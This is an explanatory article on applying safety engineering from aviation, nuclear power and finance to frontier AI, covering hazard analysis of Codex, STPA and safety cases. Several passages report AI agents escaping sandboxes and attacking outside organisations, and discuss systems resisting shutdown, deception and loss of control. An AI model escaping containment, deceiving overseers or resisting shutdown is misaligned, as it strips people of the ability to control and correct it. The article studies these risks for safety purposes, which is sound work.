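# How safety engineers and risk managers from other industries influence the development and governance of advanced AI

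## Who these safety professionals are and why they are asked to work on AI

Safety professionals are people trained in safety engineering or risk management in industries other than artificial intelligence (AI). Many work in safety-critical industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals, where a failure can kill people or do great damage. Others work for banks, insurers and large companies of every kind. Since about 2020, researchers, commentators and, most recently, a former OpenAI employee have argued that safety professionals should help manage the dangers of frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them.

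Safety practices from other industries sometimes reach AI through people, as when an AI company hires an engineer from a chemical plant or a government consults one. In other cases, AI researchers adopt only the method. One example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Few of the AI researchers who use it have worked in the industries it comes from, and a method can work much less well when the people applying it have only read about it.

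### The professions

A system safety engineer looks for ways a design could hurt someone, preferably before anyone builds it. In an ordinary week, she might spend two mornings with the designers of an aircraft's brakes, going through each function and asking what happens if a command comes late, comes twice or never comes. She might spend the rest of the week updating the hazard log and reminding colleagues whose entries are overdue. The log lists the dangers found so far, the person responsible for each and the evidence needed to close it.

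Reliability engineers have a narrower task, which is to estimate how often a part will fail. They run components on test rigs until they break, fit curves to failure records, and set the intervals at which mechanics replace a pump or a bearing. Their work overlaps with the system safety engineer's, but a perfectly reliable part can still be dangerous. A valve that opens every time on command does harm if the command was wrong. Software is the extreme case because it does not wear out. A program executes the same instructions, including any mistakes, on its thousandth run as on its first.

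Human-factors specialists study the people who operate machines. They observe crews in control rooms and cockpits, put them through simulated emergencies, and count how many alarms sound in the first minute. They then redesign the panel, checklist or shift pattern so that tired operators make fewer mistakes and recover from more of them. After a crash or an explosion, accident investigators secure the wreckage and recorders, interview witnesses, reconstruct the sequence of events and write recommendations. Between accidents, they read reports of near misses and check whether anyone acted on their last recommendations.

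Enterprise risk managers cover the whole company. They interview department heads, keep a register of things that could go badly wrong, from a lawsuit to a supplier's bankruptcy, and take the worst of them to the board. In a bank, financial risk managers limit how much traders may lose, check positions against those limits every day, and test the mathematical models that the bank's prices depend on. A bank takes on most of its risks deliberately, for profit, so its risk managers measure and limit exposure, while an engineer would usually prefer to remove the danger through design. Risk managers and engineers both count as safety professionals, but people who call for "lessons from other industries" often have only one group in mind.

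### Hazard, risk, system safety and safety framework

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as the deep water in a town swimming pool. The water is a hazard even at night, when the doors are locked and nobody is swimming.

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Roping off the deep end of a pool from children who cannot swim lowers the risk, although the deep water is still a hazard. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Suppose wet tiles cause 50 sprained wrists a year, and the pool can expect one drowning in 50 years. The drowning then counts as 0.02 deaths a year, and a manager who counts incidents will spend the whole budget on tiles. Rare but severe events therefore need separate attention, and the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) treats this attention as a requirement for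 competent risk management.

*System safety* is the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including people and organisations, rather than of its individual parts. Suppose a child drowns in a pool even though the lifeguard was awake and qualified, her chair was where the plan put it, and the water was clean. The low sun threw a glare across the deep end, and the manager had cut the second lifeguard from the afternoon shift to save money. Nobody had ever told the manager that the second chair was there because of the glare. A system safety engineer would notice that the manager lacked the information needed for that decision, which an engineer inspecting the parts one by one would miss.

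The last term, *safety framework*, comes from AI. It means an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The pool's equivalent is a notice at the entrance that staff will clear the water when they can no longer see the drain at the bottom of the deep end. Setting the condition and the response in advance is better than deciding in the moment, but the pool's own staff must still judge, on a busy Saturday, whether they can see the drain.

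The highest level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, is "critical". The company pledged to pause development at that level until it had worked out better controls. In July 2026 several AI safety experts thought that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached that level already, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). People outside the company were arguing with it about how dangerous its models were.

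### Calls for outside expertise, 2020 to 2026

An early call for safety professionals to work on AI appears near the end of a mathematical paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020). Holtman designed an input terminal through which people could correct the goals of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-like general abilities, or force it to switch itself off. He borrowed his approach from the engineering of physical systems, in which designers combine several safety layers that fail in different ways, so that one fault does not defeat them all. He proved some properties of his layer in a model, then asked how anyone would decide that a real machine built to the design was safe enough to turn on.

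His answer goes by way of a bridge. The designer simulates the bridge under many plausible conditions and requires, for every piece of steel, that

computed force < strength of the steel / *f*

where *f* is a safety factor, say 3. Why 3? Some of the uncertainty it covers is easy to measure: the manufacturer knows how much the strength of its beams varies. Records of past storms and traffic give a rougher guide to future ones. For the oscillations that wind and traffic can set off together, neither analysis nor repeated simulation gives a firm estimate. No calculation delivers the number 3 from these ingredients. The designer uses it because the profession has settled on how to choose such numbers, and Holtman calls the arrangement that does the settling a safety culture: a consensus, attached to a particular type of technology, that provides written and unwritten rules for making safety decisions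 under fundamental uncertainty.

This is more exact than the everyday idea that a good safety culture means people take care. Holtman treats a safety culture as a way to decide whether to ship or abandon a product when science alone can't settle the matter. He expected existing industries to each extend their own rules to cover AGI, rather than a single AGI safety culture to emerge. AGI safety would then depend in part on the quality of the dialogue between these existing safety cultures and the academic safety researchers, policy makers and activists who work across industries. This is a modest claim, since it makes engineers from older industries only one party to the dialogue. It also assumes that AGI would arrive as a component that car makers or factory owners decide whether to install. General-purpose models have instead come from software companies, which make the first safety decisions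 before any older industry sees the product.

Hendrycks' 2024 textbook treats AI safety as part of safety engineering, draws on how aeroplanes and nuclear power plants are managed, and refers students to the field's standard works. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in April 2025, accused AI companies of developing their risk practices "in a vacuum" and reinventing what cybersecurity, finance and other fields already had.

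The best-known call came from David Robinson, whose essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. He was partly criticising an arrangement he had helped to build, since he had also led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

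Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. In a radio interview a week later (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026), he granted that this had worked well for chatbots. He thought it was far too little for agents, AI systems that take actions in the world, because some had broken out of their test environments that summer and attacked outside organisations. He explained what he wanted instead with the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Other safeguards protect the passengers from that mistake, but in his view AI companies have no such infrastructure yet.

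A former OpenAI safety employee wrote that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", as quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Tom's Hardware's summary of his essay, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, identifies these people as safety experts in fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation. Some of the coverage went further than he did. Engadget's article is titled *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, but in the words it quotes, he asks the companies for redundancy and "careful, time-consuming planning". His essay was about culture, and he added only in the interview that government could make this kind of redundancy an expectation.

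### The argument and its weakest premise

These authors write for different readers and do not set out their reasoning in the same way, but a common argument runs through most of what they say:

1. Frontier AI can cause severe harm.
2. Other industries have learned to manage severe harm.
3. Their methods carry over to AI, at least in part.
4. AI companies do not yet use those methods well.

If all of this is true, AI companies and the governments that oversee them have something to learn from other industries. Holtman's account of safety culture explains why they need people from those industries as well as textbooks. Some of the rules a bridge engineer uses to make decisions are unwritten, and the written ones leave room for numbers that rest partly on expert gut feeling. An AI company can learn the written rules from books, but for the rest it needs someone who has been present when engineers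 argued over such decisions.

Politicians dispute the claim of severe harm more loudly than any other claim on the list. The Straits Times reports that President Trump calls the criticism that AI is dangerous a "hoax". The companies can't easily agree with him, because they have published frameworks that describe in some detail what a dangerous model could do. Robinson worries about attacks on power and water supplies, which he considers the nearer danger, and about a system that pursues its own agenda and resists being shut down, which he considers somewhat further off.

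Other industries have mostly learned to manage severe harm, but they learned largely from disasters, which complicates the case for applying their methods to AI. Holtman notes that safety cultures often change because earlier practices ended in disaster, and Tom's Hardware describes the lessons of aviation and nuclear power as the product of hundreds of incidents and thousands of deaths. Robinson wants AI companies to give up trial and error, yet much of what he admires in aviation came from carefully recording and studying errors. He also thinks that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown, and nobody could investigate it and do better next time. AI companies can therefore borrow the general discipline (redundancy, independent checks, a habit of reporting mistakes) more than the detailed knowledge of what breaks. Nuclear power offers some encouragement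 here, because its engineers had to reason about accidents that had not yet happened. In 1975, the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated the chances of a core meltdown, four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

Industries also differ in what they count as managing a risk. Society accepts more deaths per kilometre from cars than from aircraft, and Holtman points out that the safety cultures of the two industries reflect this. He adds that some safety cultures prioritize limiting legal liability over protecting everyone concerned. An AI company that asks another industry for help will also get that industry's compromises between safety and other goals.

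AI Frontiers describes engineers at AI companies who start from the technology when they should start from the risk. They measure what a model can do but do not work through a whole scenario, including who wants to cause harm, what obstacles they face, and what damage would result. Developers will underestimate the danger if they ignore what a malicious person stands to gain, or overestimate it if they ignore practical obstacles. AI Frontiers also criticizes the companies for giving risk assessment new names, such as "red-teaming" and "evaluations", though it calls this confusing but harmless. The new names may do some harm, because an AI evaluation usually measures a capability, which is only one part of a risk assessment. A company that mistakes it for the whole assessment will believe it has finished when most of the work remains.

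OpenAI rejects the charge. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's opposing account is strong evidence because he saw 12 launches from inside the company. OpenAI has also split up the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes this as the third safety structure the company has dismantled. Reorganisations prove little by themselves, because the same people may do the same work in other teams. Still, safety-critical industries commonly separate the people who check a design from those who have to deliver it, whereas OpenAI folded safety back into research in July 2026.

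The most disputed of the four premises is that methods from other industries carry over to AI. Even its advocates disagree about which industry AI resembles. Robinson learned at OpenAI what was missing there, but his years at the company give him no particular authority on whether a reactor operator could supply it.

### Which industry AI resembles

AI Frontiers gives the most systematic answer. It identifies four features of AI risk that no other single field combines, and for each feature it looks for a discipline with experience of it.

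| Feature of AI risk | Discipline with experience of it | What AI companies could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Fast change: a new model every few months makes earlier risk estimates obsolete | Financial risk management | One named owner for each type of risk, and a committee in which the owners meet regularly |
| Adversaries: people misuse models, and AI agents take actions nobody wanted | Cybersecurity | The FAIR framework, which analyses the attacker and the defences separately |
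| Breadth: harms range from abusive images to biological weapons | Enterprise risk management | Two audit teams, one inside the company and one outside it |
| Harm to society at large: the damage falls on people other than the developer | Environmental risk assessment | Assessments that combine several kinds of harm and give different weights to different kinds of evidence |

Three of these four disciplines belong to risk managers, and none covers the engineers of aircraft or reactors. AI Frontiers leaves them out on purpose. It argues that mining deals with fairly simple scenarios in which a machine malfunctions and hurts a worker, though engineers who look after the dams that hold back mining waste might disagree. It excludes nuclear power because the technology in the plants changes slowly, so methods developed for it will not suit a field that changes as quickly as AI.

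The scheme is a useful overview, but taking the features one at a time hides how they interact. The cap on a trader's losses works because the bank loses its own money when the trader is wrong, so it has every reason to enforce the cap. If an AI model helps a terrorist, the developer loses little compared with the victims, so a committee of risk owners inside the company has a weaker motive to act than its counterpart in a bank. Speed and breadth also conflict. A trading desk can lose millions in seconds, and its controls have to keep up, while a thorough environmental assessment that gathers several kinds of evidence about several kinds of harm takes time that a company with a launch next month may not have. An analysis of the attacker also assumes that the analyst can describe the attacker, but when the possible attacker is the model, its abilities change with each release.

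Robinson disagrees with AI Frontiers about nuclear power. He sees nuclear plants and busy airports as the models to copy, and much of what he admires is the slow planning that AI Frontiers considers a bad fit for AI. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different safety measures. AI Frontiers calls for techniques for estimating risk, and an estimate that took years to prepare is of no use for a model that its developer will replace in months. Robinson wants layers of protection that keep one person's mistake from becoming a catastrophe, and these do not go out of date when the model changes.

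They still disagree about speed. AI Frontiers accepts the pace of AI and says risk management must adapt to it. Robinson thinks the pace is the problem, complaining of a company that "sprints from one launch to the next", and he blames the mismatch between nuclear methods and AI schedules on the schedules. His position is coherent, but it makes his proposal far more demanding than it sounds. A company that seriously adopted nuclear-style planning would release fewer models and release them later, and no AI company is likely to accept this just because a visiting engineer recommends it.

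The comparison with aviation and nuclear power has another limit, which Robinson partly concedes. The tired mechanic in his example is not trying to crash the plane. Redundancy works best when the layers fail by accident and independently of each other. Two safeguards that each fail once in a hundred times will then fail together once in ten thousand. An intruder who searches for the weak spot in each layer can make joint failure much more likely than that. In the radio interview, Robinson observed that companies are training models that are, among other things, very good at escaping the sandboxes (sealed test environments) that hold them. If models become better at getting out than people are at keeping them in, he said, everything depends on whether the model wants to do the right thing when nobody is looking. The study of how to bring that about is called alignment, a term Robinson thinks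 the AI industry has yet to define properly. Aviation has no method for that part of the problem, but its methods can help with missed handovers and warnings that never reach the person in charge. Ordinary failures like these can defeat even a good alignment method.

### Outside the company and outside the field

Constantin reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied to Robinson by saying the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving its live monitoring of models and working more with outside testers. AI executives had also said, after a White House meeting a few days before the essay appeared, that they would bring in outside analysts. These promises resemble what Robinson asked for, but they may not be the same.

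People who work outside AI companies don't necessarily come from outside the AI field. The outside testers of AI models mostly work for third-party evaluators, independent organisations that test an AI company's models or review its safety work. Their staff usually come from the AI field. They have read the same papers as the people they check, and some used to work with them. Robinson himself has been outside an AI company but still in the field since he resigned. By "other people", he means those who know how to run a reactor or an airport. People with experience in other industries can also work inside an AI company. For example, a process safety engineer who leaves an oil refinery for a job at OpenAI brings knowledge from outside the field, at least for her first years.

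Distance from the company and distance from the AI field protect against different failures. People the company does not pay find it easier to report that a model is too dangerous to release, whatever their training. People from another industry may notice problems that AI researchers have stopped seeing or never learned to look for, such as nobody having the authority to stop a test at three in the morning, or the only person who understands the alarm being on holiday. Being independent of the company does not give someone this knowledge, and a refinery engineer who has it may still find her objections as easy to overrule as anyone else's if she is on the company's payroll.

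The line between outsiders and AI specialists is blurry. A cybersecurity specialist who has attacked language models for five years is both, and an aviation engineer who joins an organization that evaluates AI will slowly become an AI specialist, with the field's blind spots as well as its skills. It is therefore useful to ask what any outsider learned to do before coming to AI, and whether the new job gives them the access and standing to do it.

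## Hazard analysis applied to AI models and the companies that build them

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Analysts do it before estimating risk, because they can't judge the likelihood of an accident they haven't thought of. An early attempt inside an AI company was OpenAI's analysis of Codex, a language model that wrote computer code from instructions in ordinary English.

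### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

OpenAI made Codex by training one of its GPT models further on public code from the website GitHub. The hazard analysis assumed that customers would reach the model through a programming interface or through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. OpenAI carried out the analysis itself, and the published account mentions no request from a regulator or customer. Its primary authors were Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who worked at OpenAI at the time, and Pamela Mishkin. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, first reported the main findings. In it, OpenAI said it hoped to encourage a norm of detailed impact analysis in major machine learning projects. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the full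 method.

The team began by testing Codex because nobody knew quite what it could do, whereas an engineer analysing a brake already knows what the brake does. Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It failed to write correct code for several processes running at the same time. It did best on tasks that fit into a single function or module, and one word in the instruction often determined whether the code was correct. Khlaaf and colleagues admit that testing a system's abilities before assessing its risks may seem backwards. But every risk assessment relies on some knowledge of how the system fails, and for Codex the team had to produce that knowledge first.

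The team then looked for hazards in how people might use the model, mismatches between its behaviour and the user's intentions, the product's design, the law, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. To rank the hazards, they adapted MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety. Standard definitions of severity did not cover every harm a language model might cause, so the team added others, such as radicalisation, discrimination and "consequential error", in which false information leads people or institutions to make decisions that damage someone's life.

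Each hazard received a number for severity and a letter for likelihood, and the pair determined what the company should do about it.

| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| Critical (2) | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
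| Major (3) | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| Minor (4) | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Codex might, for example, help a hostile group build software for aircraft or weapons. The team rated this hazard 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex was not capable enough in 2022 to provide that help. A more capable model would move the same hazard to 1D or 1C, and under the scheme the company must stop at 1C. The team therefore decided to keep testing the model's abilities for as long as the product existed.

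Two other hazards started at 2B, where the scheme also calls for an immediate stop. One was biased code, such as a program that sorts people by gender and allows for only two. The other was the model's tendency to produce more bugs when given buggy code, which could create security holes for everyone who used the finished program. The team proposed filters, usage rules, code-checking tools and further training, and judged that these would bring both hazards down to 2C, where senior managers may decide to carry on. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that how far each control lowers a rating is an open question, so the move from 2B to 2C was a judgement. The managers entitled to accept the remaining risk also had a product to sell, though the scheme required them to accept that risk in writing.

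Many of the other findings concern the people who use the tool. Programmers might come to trust Codex so much that they stopped checking its work, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel". Novices might accept code that looked right but did something else. The team proposed some small, practical remedies, such as highlighting the generated code, adding a short delay so that people read it, and never completing "f" as "female", though "fem" might be enough to justify that completion. The list also includes export controls, lost programming jobs and the energy used by computing. The designers of a code assistant can do much less about those, and the team proposed research on the economic effects instead of a fix.

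The norm OpenAI had hoped for is hard to find in what AI companies later published. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, cite the Codex work as a case of preliminary hazard analysis, which lists and ranks hazards at an early stage. They wrote their review to make AI companies aware of techniques that, as they put it, would be obvious to risk managers in other industries. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked at how companies' safety frameworks describe the search for hazards. He found workshops, exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasts, but no detailed account of any structured method. The same frameworks contain a good deal about testing what models can do. In the Codex project, such tests were preparation for the hazard analysis, but companies seem to have kept up the testing more than the analysis.

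### How STPA works

The Codex table lists each hazard in its own row, and it has no obvious row for the case in which a test team writes an accurate report and managers read it carefully, but the two groups mean different things by "passed". System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, is meant to find such cases. It treats accidents as failures of control, in which a controller gave the wrong command or gave the right one too late, often because feedback was missing or misleading. The controller may be a person, a committee or a computer program. Engineers use STPA in aviation, car making, rail and defence. It doesn't assign probabilities, which Leveson doubts anyone can know for systems of this kind.

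An invented company can illustrate the method. It runs an AI assistant that answers questions from the public, including questions about medicines, and it releases a new version every month. A test team tries each version and writes a report for the release board, a group of five managers who meet on Tuesdays to decide whether to release the new version.

The analyst starts by naming the losses, which are outcomes the people concerned refuse to accept, and the hazards that can lead to them. Here the loss is a serious injury to someone who followed the assistant's advice. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than most engineers do, to mean a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In this company, the hazard is that the public can use a version of the assistant that recommends dangerous doses. Nobody is harmed until someone asks it for a dose, such as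 a parent with a feverish child. The analyst then restates the hazard as a constraint that the public must never have access to such a version.

The next step is to draw who controls what and what feedback they get. The board controls the deployed model, because it can release a version, block some kinds of question or withdraw the version. The board also controls the test team by giving it orders and deadlines. The test team sends the board a report before each release. Once a version is in use, the test team gets a weekly summary of usage records and users' complaints. The drawing shows a gap in the feedback, because nothing obliges the test team to pass the complaints on to the board. The board could therefore approve June's version without hearing how May's had behaved.

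The analyst then takes each command in the drawing and asks whether it could become unsafe in any of four standard ways. For the board's commands to the deployed model, the answers might be these:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the release decision |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The board leaves a version in service after users have reported dangerous doses |
| Giving it causes the hazard | The board releases a version that recommends dangerous doses |
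| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The board releases a version before the test team has finished the dosage tests |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The board blocks medical questions after a complaint, then lifts the block before anyone has tested the repair |

The analyst leaves the question of how each unsafe command could happen, and whether the company already has a safeguard against it, to the fourth step, which traces the scenarios behind the command. In the case of the early release, the dosage tests need a pharmacist, who comes in only on Thursdays. The report's summary page lists only the tests that the model failed, so on Tuesday, with the dosage tests unfinished, it shows "no failures" and the board approves the release. This happens even though the pharmacist, the testers and the managers have all done their jobs. The same hazard can also arise if the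 developers change the model on Monday night, because the board then relies on a report that is accurate only for the previous version.

From these scenarios the analyst can write a safety requirement that the release software must refuse any new version until the test team has marked every required test as finished and passed for that exact version. This deals with both the absent pharmacist and the Monday night change, which an instruction to the board to take special care over medical questions would not do. An outsider could also check in an afternoon whether the company complies.

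In this example, STPA can help analysts see that a release depends on the dosage tests and question whether those tests are any good. They still need a pharmacist and someone who knows how language models go wrong to write tests that catch the dangerous answers.

### Trials of STPA on frontier AI

Mylius tried STPA during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He applied the method's four steps to a published sketch of a safety case for a model that an AI company uses internally. He found technical, human, organisational and operational causes of harm that the sketch had not spelled out, and places where feedback was missing. He concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may overlook.

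The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. As Mylius notes, the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and gaps are easier to find in a sketch than in the work of a company's whole safety staff. He also did not have a second team brainstorm about the same system for the same number of hours, and he grants that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. His trial is therefore better evidence for being systematic than for using STPA in particular. He recommends repeating it on a real system with information from the developers.

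Mylius also argues that because STPA records which hazards follow from each unsafe command, analysts can see which parts of the work to redo when a company changes a monitoring tool or a reporting line. He adds that the analysis shows where a company needs capability thresholds, because it identifies controls that work only as long as a model lacks some ability. He expects that breaking the analysis into small, well-defined tasks would let language models do some of it. This might help a company with a release every few weeks, but it is the least well supported of his claims. He cites researchers who think such uses of language models should be treated as experimental until they are proven to work. A language model would also add little if it overlooked the same things people do, since the method is meant to catch what people overlook.

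In a second paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (December 2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues observed that AI researchers use "loss of control" for very different events, from the sudden escape of a powerful system to a society gradually becoming dependent on AI. They thought Leveson's theory of accidents, which underlies STPA, could bring order to the discussion because it treats every accident as involving a loss of control of some kind. They went through the parts of a simple control loop and asked how an advanced AI might disrupt each one. The person in charge may be too slow to follow what the AI is doing. The AI may have become so valuable that the organisation cannot do without it. Regulators may have set no limits for the operator to enforce, because the technology developed faster than the rules.

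They turned the answers into a table of prompts for the fourth step of STPA. This is a sensible division of labour, because an analyst from the railways knows how to trace a scenario but may not know which peculiarities of AI to look for, and the table lists them. The differences in speed between people and AI matter most for commands that come at the wrong time or last too long or too short, since an AI may have finished before a human supervisor has read the first alert.

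Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only a small part of the problem. In their loop, humans control a process that contains an AI, and they consider only the period when the system is running. They leave out groups of AI agents working together, the layers of management above the operator, and people who try to subvert the controls. Release decisions like the one in the example therefore fall mostly outside their scope. They also did not compare their approach with other methods, and they do not know whether it would work for an AI much more capable than people. They note that weaker minds sometimes control stronger ones, as when a chief executive runs an organisation of thousands, but concede that an AI may differ from an organisation in its speed and its capacity for deception. They suggest that if nobody can draw a structure that would keep such a system under control, trying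 to draw one is still useful because it gives the designers a reason not to build the system.

Some people who want AI companies to learn from other industries prefer other techniques to STPA. Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques and gave STPA the weakest of their three grades, "encouraged". They strongly recommended risk matrices, the type of grid the Codex team had used.

### Analysing a model with no defined use

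Engineers certify an aircraft for particular loads, altitudes and weather, but a general-purpose AI model has no such limits. The same model may help a child with fractions, a clerk with a contract and a chemist with a synthesis, and its developer will not hear about most of these uses. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without a defined range of operation, the number of applications makes evaluating such a model's safety "intractable". The Codex paper, which she worked on a year earlier, supports this argument. Although Codex had the comparatively narrow task of writing code, the hazards identified in the paper ranged from misgendered users to weapons.

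The history of aviation gives her argument some support. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, reports that Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. The subsystem's record in the tanker was poor evidence that it would be safe in the airliner.

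Khlaaf still recommends hazard analysis for AI, building on the military standard that the Codex team had adapted. She criticizes assessments that measure a model's general properties without regard to where it will operate. Her remedy comes from automated driving, where engineers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the vehicle should behave properly, such as motorways, daylight and dry roads. An analyst can then list the hazards within those conditions and look for ways the vehicle might end up outside them. The domain of an AI assistant might be questions from adults about one company's products.

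This works well for the firm that sells the products, but it is much less attractive to the developer of the underlying model, which is selling the model's generality. The developer could forbid uses that nobody has analysed, but it would lose the customers who wanted them. It could also ask every customer to define a domain and do the analysis. But the customer, which may be a dentist's office with four employees, understands the use and has no access to the model's internals.

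STPA partly avoids the problem because the analyst can examine the company as well as the model. Mylius points out that a model works alongside filters, monitors, identity checks and incident procedures, and that many hazards arise from how these interact. The people who run these safeguards have defined jobs, even if the model does not. In the hypothetical release decision, the confusion over unfinished tests would be dangerous whatever the public asked the assistant about.

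The losses at the top of the analysis still depend on which uses somebody has imagined. The invented company tests doses because it thought of medicines. If it never thought of people asking how to rewire a house, it could follow its release procedure perfectly and still fail to prevent the next accident. Khlaaf's objection therefore defeats any claim to have shown that a general-purpose model is safe for every use. It is a much weaker objection to an analysis of how a company makes decisions about the model, provided nobody treats that analysis as proof that the model is safe for every use.

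### Whether added controls cause accidents

STPA produces safety requirements, many of which add a control to the system, such as a check, an alarm or a second signature. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that failure is a normal possibility in complex systems. Kroll and colleagues describe a long dispute between Perrow and researchers who study unusually reliable organisations. Both sides agree that accidents emerge from complexity, but they disagree about whether extra controls help or only add complexity that causes new accidents.

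The invented company has already created a problem of this kind, because its release software blocks any version that lacks a full set of test results. Suppose that on a Friday evening users report that the assistant is recommending ten times the right dose of a common painkiller. An engineer fixes the fault within the hour, but the fix is a new version with no test results, and the pharmacist needed for the tests is not due until Thursday. The software therefore blocks the fix, and the dangerous version stays in use until at least Thursday.

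Real controls have caused worse harm. Kroll and colleagues mention a popular security program that people had installed to protect their computers. A badly formatted update to it forced a large share of the world's computers to stop and restart, which disrupted transport and financial markets.

Kroll and colleagues report and endorse Leveson's reply that controls do harm when engineers bolt them onto a system and then let the two drift apart. She argues that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model. The invented company would do this by adding the release software to the drawing as another controller and applying the four questions to it, asking, for example, what happens if it refuses a version that the public urgently needs. The company would then find the Friday evening problem on paper, and could let the board go back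 to an earlier, fully tested version without waiting for new results.

Leveson's preferred solution is a redesign that removes the hazard. For example, the assistant could answer every question about doses by displaying the medicine's official leaflet word for word. The company would then no longer rely on the model to get the dose right, so it could drop the dosage tests and the part of the lock that depends on them. This change reduces both risk and complexity, so Perrow's objection does not apply to it.

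Leveson's reply is convincing if somebody keeps an accurate model of the system, which is hard to do at an AI company. AI models and the people around them change every few months. When OpenAI moved its safety work back into research in July 2026, any diagram of who reported to whom would have needed revision. A company can also remove one hazard by redesign much more easily than it can remove all the hazards of a product that will attempt almost any task, so it relies on added controls more than an aircraft designer would like.

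Kroll and colleagues caution that an analysis holds only within the frame the analyst has chosen, and that the more detailed the frame, the more tempting it is to assume that a system that passes is safe. They also leave open whether Leveson's methods will be as useful for AI as they have been elsewhere. Part of the difficulty is that developers specify an AI system's behaviour mostly through examples, while engineers wrote instructions for the systems on which she based her theory.

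### Whether AI companies use STPA

The closest public case is at Google, whose parent company also owns the AI developer Google DeepMind. In 2021 Google published an account of a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of its services. According to Mylius, they found defects, and finding these sooner would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot shows that a large software company can use the method with little staff time, but it did not concern the safety of AI models.

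None of the company safety frameworks that Mylius considered in September 2025 described a systematic hazard analysis of frontier models, using STPA or any other method. Companies may do more than they publish, and Koessler and Schuett assumed in 2023 that some already used certain established techniques in some situations. But an AI company that had adopted STPA for its models would have had little reason to hide it.

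Mylius thinks companies may be holding back because they find the method slow, fear that it costs too much, or lack people who know it. He answers that an analyst can start with the worst losses, and that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. Much of the diagram would also carry over from one model to the next, which matters when five months may be longer than the gap between releases. He proposes a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare their list of hazards with the company's existing list, and record the hours spent. He also asks companies to name their method of hazard analysis in their safety frameworks, so that outsiders can judge the companies' claims about their models' risks.

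## Safety cases and the dispute over how AI researchers use them

A hazard analysis produces a list of dangers and requirements for controlling them. Someone must then decide whether the controls are good enough to go ahead, and engineers write a safety case to support that decision. AI researchers have adopted safety cases much more readily than STPA, but some people who study safety cases in older industries are unhappy with how AI researchers use them.

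### From British reactors to the Nimrod

Safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety had traditionally meant following specific rules about a product's design. Buhl, Sett and colleagues report in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt this approach, because it gave companies little reason to look for dangers that the rules did not cover. For instance, a company could comply with a rule about the thickness of a tank's wall without asking what would happen if somebody filled the tank with the wrong liquid.

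A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which must define what "safe enough" means for its system, argue that the system meets that standard and supply the evidence. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. British regulations have required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, and the practice has spread to military aircraft, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

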